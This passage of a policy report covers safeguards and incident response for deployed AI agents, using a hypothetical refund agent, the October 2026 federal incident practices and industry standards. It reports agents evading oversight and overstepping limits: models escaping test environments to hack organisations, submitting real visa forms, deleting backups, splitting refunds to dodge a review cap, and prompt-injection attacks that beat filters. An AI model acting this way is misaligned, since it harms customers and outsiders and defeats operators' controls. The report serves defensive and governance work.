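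A tool filter would also have less effect, because every refund request needs the payment tool. The filter could stop the agent from changing a customer's address, but preventing a bad payment would depend on the limits on amount and card. Letting the agent look up data freely would be unsafe too, because it emails customers and could send one customer's details to another.

### Guarantees and filters

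Some safeguards prevent a failure by design, such as the payment tool that finds the original card itself. That guarantee holds only if the software works as intended and nobody gives the agent another way to pay, and the retailer can test both conditions. Filters and instructions only make failure less likely, because they depend on a model's interpretation and attackers can adapt to them.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports an agent design that let no attacks through on AgentDojo, no matter how many attempts the attacker had. But the researchers supplied the correct policy for each task, and a deployer would have to write those policies itself. If the retailer's policy wrongly allowed refunds on orders that never shipped, the retailer could lose money even if the agent followed the policy perfectly.

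A cap is most valuable when a filter turns out to be weaker than expected. Suppose 1,000 attacks a month reach the refund agent, each successful one collects the maximum, and the success rates match those in Chen and colleagues' tests. That last assumption is generous to the filter, for the reasons above. The retailer would lose:

| Defence and type of attack | Success rate | Loss with a $2,000 limit | Loss with a $100 cap |
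|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attacks | 13.3% | $266,000 | $13,300 |
| Markers and tool filter, standard attacks | 0.4% | $8,000 | $400 |
| Markers and tool filter, adapted attacks | 8% | $160,000 | $8,000 |

If the retailer relied on the filter alone, its loss could rise from $8,000 to $160,000 once attackers adapted. With both the filter and the cap, the loss would be $8,000 even after attackers adapted.

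### Making failure reversible

The overnight hold on refunds suggested earlier helps only if someone notices the problem before morning. If checks during the hold caught 80% of the 100 unauthorised refunds, the greatest loss under the $100 cap would fall from $10,000 to $2,000. But if the retailer usually discovers fraud from complaints that arrive three days later, the hold would save very little. The retailer should measure how long it takes to detect bad refunds before deciding how long to hold them. It could also pay trusted customers at once and hold only unusual claims.

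Organisations can stage an agent's changes to records. The agent writes its changes to a separate copy, and other software checks them before updating the real records. If the agent suddenly proposes to close 4,000 orders, the software can reject the whole batch. Keeping the previous version of each record lets staff restore one customer's details without undoing changes to other customers' records.

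Backups protect against larger losses if the agent's credentials can't reach them and staff regularly practise restoring from them. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's backups along with its database, and the Swedish television producers discovered too late that theirs had failed.

Some actions can't be usefully undone. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer can't reverse the disclosure. For such actions, the retailer needs to limit the agent's access beforehand. For instance, the email tool could send messages only to the email address on the order and remove any other customer's details from them.

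### What the safeguards cost

A cap costs almost nothing to run in software, but it sends more work to clerks, as do blocked requests. If Shavit's looser check held up 27.6% of the refund agent's requests, clerks would have 2,760 more to review each month. At two minutes each, that would take 92 hours. Adding the second model would reduce this to about 70 hours. A retailer might accept that extra work for an agent that can change bank details, but probably not for one that pays $40 refunds to the original card.

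Safeguards vary widely in how much delay they add. A 10-millisecond rule check would add less than a tenth of a second to a request with eight tool calls. Shavit's second model took about 3.6 seconds for each flagged call. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the setup that checked actions and cleaned tool results took more than 15 minutes per task, compared with 15 seconds for the undefended agent, so a customer waiting in a chat window would probably leave. The setup also processed three times as much text, which would raise the bill from the model's supplier.

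Upkeep is easier to underestimate. The retailer has to update the rules whenever its returns policy changes, and decide what the agent may do with each new tool. Shavit had to sort 69 tools by hand into those that only read the user's data and those that could affect the outside world. Because defences can interfere with one another, the retailer also has to retest them all together after changing any of them.

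Strict checks create a new way for the service to fail. If software refuses every action it can't verify, an hour's outage of the policy engine or identity service stops all refunds for that hour. The retailer should accept this for payments, because paying refunds without checks during an outage would give fraudsters a reason to cause one. It could still let the agent answer general questions about the returns policy, because that doesn't require access to customer records.

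A retailer with a small budget should start with inexpensive measures that work by design: a separate identity for the agent, refunds only to the original card, and caps on each payment and on the daily total. It can then add boundary markers and test whether they help with its own requests. It should add a heavier filter only if tests show that it stops attacks the existing limits would let through and that the agent can still do its job.

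## What should a deployer do when an agent goes wrong?

Even with well-designed limits, a retailer's agent will sometimes pay the wrong people or tell customers something false. The retailer then has to stop the agent, find out what happened, put right what it can and decide when to start again. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have a tested plan for cyber incidents, but few have updated it for AI. In an abstract for NIST's May workshop on AI incidents (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are revising their response plans.

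### Why ordinary cyber plans fit badly

Cyber incident plans usually assume an intruder. Staff find out how the intruder got in, lock them out and restore the damaged systems. The refund agent doesn't have to break in because the retailer gave it valid credentials, so software that looks for unfamiliar logins won't raise an alarm while the agent pays false claims.

An incident may also have no attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents that included such cases. It lists unauthorised decisions and user error among the unintentional ways AI fails. A response team that starts by looking for an attacker could lose a day on such a case.

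The cause may also be in a model that the deployer can't inspect. The retailer can repair its own payment software, but it can't examine the supplier's model to find out why an update changed the agent's behaviour. It may have to restart the agent with a new limit that makes the fault harmless, without ever learning what caused it.

The standard US guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the May workshop that the guide covers cybersecurity incidents, while AI can play several roles in an incident, such as the target or a tool for deceiving people. Much of the guide still applies to agents, because whatever the cause of an incident, the retailer needs a contact list, preserved evidence and someone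 with the authority to shut systems down.

### The ten practices of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies got out of test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published advice on handling such events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund agent and is not the agencies' wording.

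| Stage | Practice | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit the agent's access and build a quick way to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Define severity levels and rehearse an incident |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Set alerts for unusual totals and repeated refunds |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant a bad refund and check that the alert goes off |
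| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy trajectories to storage the agent can't reach |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Withdraw the payment tool and cancel credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the gap and test the repair |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact customers and the agent's supplier |
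| Report | 9. Notify government | Find out beforehand which bodies to tell |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish what other deployers could use |

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add only that they "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that they focus particularly on models that developers haven't yet released or that have reduced safeguards. A refund agent that makes eight tool calls per request is very different from these systems. Yet the NSA (2026), in its press release, strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

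The retailer can ignore the advice on stopping agents from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it only rents access to the model. Other advice suits any deployer, such as routing an agent's network access through a monitored gateway and deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios. The agencies also recommend designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which a deployer might otherwise expect only attackers to do.

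Rehearsals can be simple. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play exercise in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. The retailer could run a similar exercise with its clerks and the head of payments, using one of the frauds described earlier.

Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president told Congress in October that AI developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce so much data. For a retailer, simple rules about payment totals would catch many problems without a model, even at 80,000 tool calls a month.

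### Control incidents and near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. These limits, explicit or implicit, are meant to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation.

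A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or the information in it, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, such as when an agent hacks another company without instructions. But a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that fits the definition. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real website and submitted applications there.

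Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker directed them. They can't therefore be the primary cause of a control incident. For the refund agent, the definitions might work out like this:

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent finds an unprotected setting and raises its own payment cap | Control incident, and probably a cybersecurity incident |
| The agent tries to raise the cap, and the software refuses | Control near miss |
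| Text planted in an attachment makes the agent email a customer's address to an outsider | Cybersecurity incident |
| The agent misreads the returns policy and refuses 50 valid claims | Probably neither |

Most of the fraud considered so far would fall outside the definition of a control incident, since a fraudster instructs the agent. So would many honest mistakes that hurt customers. This is reasonable in guidance about agents that overstep their limits, but it makes the definition a poor way to decide when to activate the retailer's own plan. Staff also often can't tell at first whether anyone instructed the agent. The retailer should respond to any serious harm or unexplained behaviour, and classify it after the investigation.

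### An incident from first alert to restart

Suppose the retailer caps each refund at $100 and the daily total at $18,000, holds refunds overnight and sends larger claims to clerks. It has set no limit on the total for one order. On Sunday night the supplier updates the model, and on Monday the agent starts splitting large refunds. Instead of passing a $250 claim to a clerk, it pays $100, $100 and $50. Nobody told it to do this, and most of the customers are owed the money. (The incident and its figures are invented.)

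1. Detection. Monday's refunds total $17,500, just under the limit, and the software releases them the next morning. On Tuesday evening the total reaches $18,000 and the software stops paying. A clerk looks into it, finds several orders with three refunds each, and opens an incident.

2. Suspension. The clerk withdraws the payment tool, which the plan allows without a manager's permission. Saul (2026) advises drawing up a decision tree beforehand that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking its live service, and what doing nothing would cost. The retailer has decided that after a payment fault the agent may still answer questions about the returns policy, but that any sign of leaked data means switching it off completely. About 333 requests a day now go to clerks, which is 11 hours of work at two minutes each.

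3. Credentials. Staff revoke every key that the agent holds or has passed on, working from the list of keys, accounts and delegated permissions that they made before launch, as Saul also recommends. They disable the agent's account but don't delete it, because deleting it might remove records too.

4. Evidence. Staff copy every trajectory since Sunday, along with the agent's instructions, the model version, the payment rules and the payment system's own records. They do this before anyone edits the instructions or the supplier changes the model again. They also ask the supplier to keep its logs, which it might otherwise delete on schedule.

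5. Payments. Staff search all orders since the update, not just the ones the clerk noticed. They find 30 split claims worth $7,500, of which 14 have already been paid and 16 are on hold. Clerks judge 25 of the 30 valid. They cancel three invalid claims that are still on hold, worth $750, and release the other held payments. Two invalid claims, worth $500, have already gone out. The retailer writes this off, because pursuing two customers over its own mistake would cost nearly as much.

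6. Customers. The agent has already emailed the three customers whose payments were cancelled to say that their money is on its way. A clerk writes to correct this, explains the decision and offers a review. If the incident had exposed personal data, the retailer would also have to tell the people whose data it was, perhaps by a legal deadline.

7. Cause. With payments switched off, staff run the requests from both days through the old and new versions of the model. The old version passes large claims to a clerk and the new one splits them. The update evidently triggered the problem, but the retailer still doesn't know why the new model behaves differently. Staff also review a sample of refused claims, in case the update changed those decisions as well.

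This would be a control incident if the retailer considers $7,500 significant. The limit was meant to bring a person into the decision, and the agent got round it through a gap the retailer had left.

Before restarting the agent, the retailer might require that:

- the payment software limits the total refund for each order, and testers have failed to get round it
- the agent has handled 300 large claims with payments off and split none of them
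- none of the old credentials work
- the supplier has agreed to announce model updates in advance, or to let the retailer stay on a version it has tested
- the head of payments has approved the restart in writing.

The order limit matters most, since an instruction not to split refunds might not survive the next update.

Johnson reports that the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions about pausing and restarting projects. That makes sense for a restart, when there is time to consider the risks. But if the clerk had needed to find an executive on Tuesday evening before stopping payments, the agent could have kept splitting refunds for hours.

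### Who is responsible for what?

The supplier in this example knew the model had changed and the retailer knew the payments were wrong, so neither could have explained the incident alone. It is also unclear which of them should have tested the update on refund requests, or warned other retailers that use the same agent.

NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, on 2 November 2026. More than 400 participants discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and the report presents their views on gaps in preparedness and on who should do what. NIST still has to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. It also plans to update its guide to cyber incidents and explore new resources for model developers.

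The report records participants' opinions, so it can't show how often confused responsibilities have made an incident worse. But it does mean that a retailer can't yet look up the US government's answer to who should investigate a faulty model. Industry has begun to work on the question. The Coalition for Secure AI's (2026) incident response framework, which Hengesbaugh recommends, includes a section on provider and consumer responsibilities.

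In the meantime, the retailer can settle the practical points in its contract. The supplier could agree to answer urgent reports within four hours, keep logs for 90 days (both periods are invented) and warn the retailer when another customer finds a serious fault. The retailer should agree these terms before launch, while the supplier still wants the sale. OCC examiners may look at whether a bank can contain and recover from an agent's failure while keeping critical business going, which would be hard if the supplier didn't respond.

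### When the agent belongs to someone else

An agent can also harm an organisation that has never heard of it. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

The criticism is largely fair. Most of the ten practices concern what an agent's operator does with its own systems. They offer victims some help: operators should set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Preserved evidence could also help a victim, who usually has no other way to learn what the agent read or why it acted. But this help depends on the operator noticing the incident and following voluntary advice. The victim can also use the reporting channel only if it knows whose agent it was.

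Detection can be slow even at a leading developer. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised the delay. According to Johnson, many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. If so, some victims probably still don't know they were affected.

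Other advice may fill part of the gap. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had issued guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks. A retailer attacked by someone else's agent would handle much of the incident like any other intrusion, by blocking the agent's access, keeping its own logs and repairing whatever let the agent in. It can't recall the agent or find out whether copies are still running, so it should assume the agent may come back.

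### What a shared reporting system would need

If the retailer told other deployers about the split refunds, they could check their own order limits before the same update reached them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange for collective learning, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. According to Hoefer, the October guidance includes channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. The body that collects reports from many deployers would need at least four things to make them useful together.

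It would need common definitions, and even the agencies' own documents define control incidents differently. The NSA's press release describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, whereas the guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation and refers to limits set by the operator. If an agent got round its payment cap during a test with simulated money, one retailer could report a control incident under the guidance, while another, following the press release, could report nothing.

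Reports would also need comparable severity scores. The guidance recommends that each organisation set up its own scoring, and lists incident severity scores as an area for future work. A $7,500 error might be serious for a small shop and trivial for a supermarket chain. Deployers should therefore report the facts, such as how much money was involved, how many people were affected and whether staff could reverse the harm. The collecting body could then apply one scale to every report. It should also ask when each incident began, when someone detected it and when the deployer reported it. In the Philadelphia case, detection took months and notification took days, which suggests that better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline.

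Keeping reports confidential is harder. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that fears this has reason to report late and vaguely. The collecting body could remove names before sharing reports, but a detailed account of an unusual incident may still identify the company. The body would also have to withhold details of any flaw that attackers could still exploit. Near misses may be the easiest incidents to start with, because nobody has suffered a loss to sue over.

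Finally, as with Cyera's collection of cases, nobody could turn the reports into a rate without a count of the agents in use. A count of requests would be better, because one agent may handle 10,000 a month and another only ten. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group of retailers reports 40 incidents one year and 60 the next, while their agents' requests grow from 1 million to 3 million. The rate has fallen from 40 incidents per million requests to 20. The retailers would also have to report how they look for incidents, since a company that starts checking its refunds properly will find more incidents even if its agent hasn't changed.

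## Why do deployers write standards together, and how?

As well as sharing incident reports, deployers can write tests, contract terms and rules for agents together, which spreads the cost and lets each company learn from the others' mistakes. Most of the results are voluntary handbooks or catalogues, so they are standards only in a loose sense. Each company would prefer the others to do the work, and those that take part may write rules that suit themselves.

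### What each company gains

Suppose a good set of tests for refund agents costs $1 million to build and is worth $200,000 to each of 24 retailers. (These figures, and those in the other retailer examples below, are invented.) No retailer would build the tests alone, because it would lose $800,000. If all 24 share the cost, each pays about $42,000 and is about $158,000 better off. Even six retailers could split the cost and make a small profit, paying about $167,000 each.

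Retailers can also pool their experience of rare failures. If an agent makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 requests, a retailer with 10,000 requests a month will see it about once every ten months, and may dismiss it as a fluke. Together, 24 such retailers will see it two or three times a month. Ruling out more than one unauthorised refund in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean results, which one retailer would need three months to collect but 24 could collect in under four days. Pooling works only if the retailers' agents are similar and everyone checks the results properly. Otherwise, the pooled figure could hide one retailer whose agent is much worse than the rest.

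Deployers also have more bargaining power over developers when they act together. The MindForge handbook for Singapore's financial firms acknowledges that suppliers tend to decline when a customer asks how they trained their models, according to Fintech News Singapore. It is harder to refuse 24 customers who all ask the same questions. A shared list of questions saves suppliers work too, because they can prepare one set of answers.

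The last benefit is protection from other companies' agents. Suppose each of 24 retailers would have to pay $20,000 to make its agents identify their owner whenever they use another company's website. This would save each of the other 23 retailers $2,000 in tracing strange activity but save the retailer itself nothing, so no retailer would do it alone. If all 24 do it, each pays $20,000 and saves $46,000.

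### The temptation to let others pay

A retailer saves a further $42,000 if the other 23 pay for the tests and it uses them for free. The others each pay only about $1,800 more. But every retailer has the same incentive to drop out. If 19 do, the remaining five pay $200,000 each and gain nothing, so the project probably collapses.

The retailers could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all 24 join. A retailer that refused would lose its own $158,000 gain, so none could expect to benefit without paying. But a single slow legal department could block the project. If the agreement needed only 20 signatures, the project would be less likely to be blocked and no retailer would pay more than $50,000, but up to four could still benefit without paying.

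Another option is to give the tests only to those who pay. This also helps keep the tests away from fraudsters, but it prevents outsiders from checking the tests' quality. Restricting access makes less sense for rules such as identifying an agent's owner, which work better when more companies follow them. Companies are also more tempted to leave such rules to others, since a retailer that ignores the rule while the others follow it still saves $46,000 and pays nothing.

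Sometimes one company is large enough to pay for all the tests itself. A retailer to which the tests were worth $1.5 million would build them alone, and smaller retailers might get them for free. But the tests would suit the large retailer's products and payment systems, and might miss faults that matter more to the smaller ones.

The costs also continue after launch. Attackers adapt, so old tests soon make agents look safer than they are, as CAISI's hijacking experiments showed. If upkeep costs $300,000 a year, each of the 24 retailers has to pay $12,500 a year, and any of them could stop paying in any year.

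### How Project MindForge worked

A regulator can make cooperation easier by bringing companies together, so that no company has to persuade 23 competitors to take part. MAS, Singapore's central bank, did this for banks and other financial firms through Project MindForge.

The project built on earlier work. MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to the law firm Linklaters, and a consortium of financial and technology companies developed methods for applying them between 2020 and 2023. MindForge began in mid-2023 with six banks, the Association of Banks in Singapore, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Accenture. This first phase dealt with generative AI in banking and produced a white paper in May 2024.

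The second phase added insurers and investment firms, and extended the work to older kinds of AI and to agents. MAS announced that this phase involved a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and other partners. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* lists 24 financial firms: 12 banks, eight insurers and four capital markets firms. They include DBS, HSBC, Prudential and BlackRock. It also lists five industry associations and four technology and consulting companies.

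The consortium published a handbook for executives in November 2025 and completed the toolkit on 20 March 2026. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes three documents: the 26-page executive handbook, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. Members contributed examples of good practice from their own work. An Accenture team helped develop the handbook, according to *Managing AI Risk* (Singapore FinTech Association, 2026).

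### What the handbook asks for

The operational handbook has four parts, which MAS listed in the announcement that Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) reprints. They cover oversight, risk management, controls over the whole life of a system, and the skills and infrastructure that support this work. The executive handbook divides the subject into 17 considerations, which apply to agents as well as other AI. A bank should:

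- list each use of AI in an inventory and judge how much harm it could do
- check whether the intended use of data is acceptable
- build in suitable guardrails and test them before launch
- prepare a contingency plan and monitor the system once it is live
- record changes and review them where necessary.

In Linklaters' summary, none of the 17 considerations sets a spending limit or specifies which of an agent's actions need approval, so a bank has to decide both for itself, as it would with NIST's AI RMF. The consortium expects firms to do more where the risk is greater, but leaves them to judge how much more to do for a payment agent than for a chatbot.

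To continue the work on agents, MAS announced a new workgroup of MindForge members and others that will develop, among other things, ways to manage agents' risks. The workgroup is part of MAS's BuildFin.ai programme, which also produced SAFR, the framework for checking an agent's actions before they take effect. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), companies have tested SAFR in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice. SAFR is used to decide whether a particular action, such as a payment, should go ahead, whereas MindForge mainly covers how a company should organise its risk management.

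The handbook's advice on suppliers is more specific. Fintech News Singapore describes a template called an AI Card, on which a supplier states what its model is for, its technical limits, how the customer can monitor it and what data went into training. If the supplier leaves parts blank, the handbook gives the buyer three other options:

- It can test the product itself in a range of situations.
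- It can ask an independent auditor to examine what the supplier won't disclose.
- It can accept a promise of compensation, although this pays out only after the harm and can't restore customers' trust.

Fintech News Singapore also recommends contracts that require suppliers to announce important changes. Such a clause could have helped the retailer whose agent began splitting refunds after a Sunday-night update.

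### The DBS case study

The case studies come from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. DBS, a Singaporean bank, describes CodeBuddy, a coding assistant for its programmers. Before a new use of AI goes ahead, the bank assesses legal and security requirements, ethical questions, controls over deployment and how important the use is. Accountability extends to senior managers and the board. The bank tracks every model from development to retirement in a central register.

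Yeo reports that DBS's main safeguards for CodeBuddy are human oversight, strict controls on the data it can use, and a phased launch. The retailer could copy the central register and the phased launch directly. It would have to adapt the oversight, because a programmer can test suggested code before using it, while a customer receives an agent's email at once. Yeo gives no figures for errors before or after the safeguards, so the case shows how a large bank organises this work but not how much it reduces risk.

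### How the handbook relates to the regulator's guidelines

MAS was writing its own guidelines on AI risk while the consortium worked on the handbook. The guidelines set out what supervisors expect, and the handbook explains how a company might meet those expectations. The handbook's four parts match the structure of the draft guidelines. MAS plans to update the handbook as its expectations and the industry's use of AI develop.

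The final guidelines appeared on 7 October 2026, more than six months after the toolkit. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. In 2027, MAS will ask the industry what further guidance it needs on agents.

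This arrangement lets companies prepare before the guidelines take effect and lets MAS find out which expectations are practical. But it also gives 24 large firms a chance to influence how everyone interprets guidelines that will apply to those firms. Other companies could comment on the guidelines in MAS's public consultation, even if they had no say in the handbook.

### Security chiefs, open source and public comments

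Companies can also cooperate without a regulator. More than 30 chief information security officers met weekly in early 2026 through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group for people in that job. In July they published a toolkit covering agent governance, security controls, monitoring and operational risk, according to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026). SC Media, which published the article, belongs to the same company that hosts the toolkit, so the article is more an announcement than an independent assessment.

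A small group of specialists can work quickly because everyone understands the technical problems. But if only security staff write the guidance, they may overlook wrong refusals and other harms that aren't security breaches. The retailer's head of customer service would probably notice those sooner.

Banks have taken a more open approach through FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation. It is a non-profit allied with the Linux Foundation, and its members include Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, as well as technology companies such as Nvidia, according to Banking Dive. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* lists risks and suggests safeguards for each. A bank describes what it wants to use AI for, works out which risks apply and looks up the matching safeguards. The framework also shows which parts of the EU AI Act, NIST's documents and other texts cover the same topics.

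The framework started inside a FINOS interest group and became a separate open-source project in May 2025 (Eberhardt, 2025, *New Project Announcement*). Version 2.0 added a section on agents, with six new risks, including prompt injection, and a safeguard for each. Because the project is public, a bank that finds a gap can propose a change without waiting for a committee to meet. But attackers can read the catalogue too. That matters little for general safeguards such as least privilege, but a shared collection of working attacks would need more protection.

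In early 2026, NIST instead collected views by asking for comments on the security of agents, and more than 80 organisations sent substantial replies. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises them for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The organisations worked separately, so their agreement isn't a negotiated compromise, but many of them sell the kind of product they recommend.

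| Question | Where many filers agreed | Where they differed or left work to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does NIST need a new framework? | No, it should add material on agents to its existing ones | Trade associations stressed that any guidance should be voluntary |
| What is the main threat? | Indirect prompt injection | Existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Anthropic and Microsoft |
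| How should companies limit agents? | Least privilege, isolation, and checks outside the model | Cognition, which makes coding agents, wants full virtual machines instead of containers, a lighter form of isolation |
| How should agents identify themselves? | Each needs its own verifiable identity and limited permissions | Several companies proposed their own designs as the foundation |
| When should people approve actions? | When the stakes are high | Logging and monitoring standards remain underdeveloped |

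The disagreement about identity could be the most expensive for deployers. If two suppliers use incompatible identity systems, a retailer may have to pay for both or turn away customers whose agents use the one it doesn't support. Filers also proposed shared resources that a single company would struggle to build, including a public database of AI vulnerabilities and common tests for agents.

The filers prefer existing frameworks, but a September report by the Linux Foundation and FINOS, *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026), describes traditional risk frameworks as "structurally unequipped" for the speed of autonomous agents. The filers have the better case on where to start, since much of the older frameworks still works for agents, and even FINOS's framework links its safeguards to older ones. But Carter and Ellison are right that an annual review would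 miss an agent that changed its behaviour overnight.

### Who pays and who votes?

A supplier may prefer a standard that leaves responsibility with the deployer, while the deployer would like one that makes the supplier disclose more and compensate it for faults. It therefore helps to know who funded a standard and who could approve or reject its contents.

| Group | Main participants | Who pays | Who decides |
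|---|---|---|---|
| Project MindForge | Financial firms, convened by MAS | MAS's announcement gives no budget | MAS led the project, and its announcement mentions no voting rules |
| CyberRisk Collaborative | Security chiefs | The announcement gives no budget | The group wrote the toolkit together, with no published vote |
| FINOS | Banks and technology companies | Member companies | The project's maintainers accept or reject proposed changes |
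| Agentic AI Foundation | Mostly developers and vendors | Member companies | A governing board controls the budget, and each project's maintainers make technical decisions |
| NIST's request for comments | Anyone who files | US taxpayers | NIST, since filers have no vote |

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. One of these is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools. Developers have good reason to lead such work because they know how their products connect. A shared format also makes it easier for the retailer to change suppliers. But a format for requesting a refund doesn't determine whether the agent should be allowed to pay it, and deployers are better placed than developers to write rules about that.

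The line between suppliers and deployers isn't always clear. Block both builds and uses agents, and MindForge's members include companies that sell AI to its banks. The consortium behind AIUC-1 combines a standard with certification, so its participants have other interests as well.

Formal votes also matter less than who drafts the standard. TFiR reports that the software company Tetrate worked with FINOS on the six safeguards for agents, after developing its own design for agent systems. Tetrate's engineers probably understood the problem better than most bank employees who could spare only an hour a week for the work. But the engineers could also, without meaning to, have described the problem in a way that made products like Tetrate's look necessary.

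### Can competitors legally do this?

Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or other important terms of sale. Retailers may compare how often their agents make wrong payments, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed that none of their agents would refund opened headphones. Customers choose between shops partly on their returns policies, so such an agreement would remove a reason to compete. It would also be risky for all 24 retailers to agree to stop buying from a supplier that refused to fill in its AI Card.

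This leaves plenty of room to cooperate. Under the European Commission's guidelines on agreements between competitors, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone can take part in setting it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can obtain the standard on fair terms. FINOS calls its work "pre-competitive", meaning that members share the basic tools and compete on what they build with them. A group of retailers could have a lawyer set the agenda and ask an outside body to combine their incident figures so that no retailer sees a rival's sales. Each retailer should decide for itself which suppliers to use.

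### Will the largest companies write the rules for themselves?

Some companies have tried to control a standard for their own benefit. In 1980, US makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that their conduct was not immune from competition law.

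Wallsten and Oh Lam think capture is unlikely for agent security at present, because the filers come from many parts of the industry and no part is concentrated enough for one company to dictate the result. They worry more about what would follow if NIST adopted one company's system for agent identity, because every competitor would then have to build around that system. Even a voluntary standard could have this effect if courts, insurers and government buyers began to expect companies to follow it.

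A standard can reduce this danger by specifying what a safeguard must achieve and leaving the design open. For example, it can require that the retailer be able to cancel an agent's credentials within one minute, rather than require one company's identity service, so that several products can compete. The group can also ask for two independent products that meet a requirement before adopting it. A company that can afford three full-time staff to attend meetings still has an advantage, but these measures make it harder to turn that advantage into a monopoly.

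### Who is missing from the room?

A shop with ten employees can't send someone to a standards meeting every week. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST in a filing that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that no other filer raised the point directly. Amazon is the only retailer on their list of filers, and it also sells AI services.

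MindForge answers part of this objection. Its five industry associations represent many companies that weren't members, and its advice scales with a firm's size and use of AI. Small companies also benefit when a large one pays for work they can use for free. Still, a 173-page handbook is more useful to a bank with a risk department than to a small lender. A group that wants small deployers to follow its advice should test a draft with several of them and cut whatever they can't manage.

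The absence of customers is a harder problem. Rajah & Tann's list of MindForge members includes no consumer group. Suppose the 24 retailers consider building a second set of tests to find valid claims that their agents wrongly refuse. The tests would cost $1 million and save customers $3 million, but the retailers would gain only $10,000 each, or $240,000 in total, from fewer complaints. They therefore wouldn't build the tests even if they cooperated perfectly.

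Inviting a consumer group to comment on the final draft wouldn't change that calculation. The group would need to take part when the retailers choose what to test, and somebody would have to pay for its time. Even then, the retailers could refuse to fund the second set of tests. A regulator may have to require those tests or pay for them, because the people who benefit can't easily organise to do either.

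### Is it too early, and are there already too many documents?

Early standards can preserve bad ideas. If retailers had agreed in 2025 that a clerk must approve every refund, many would have built systems around a safeguard that later proved surprisingly weak in tests. MAS's decision to consult again on agents in 2027 suggests it doesn't think it has all the answers yet.

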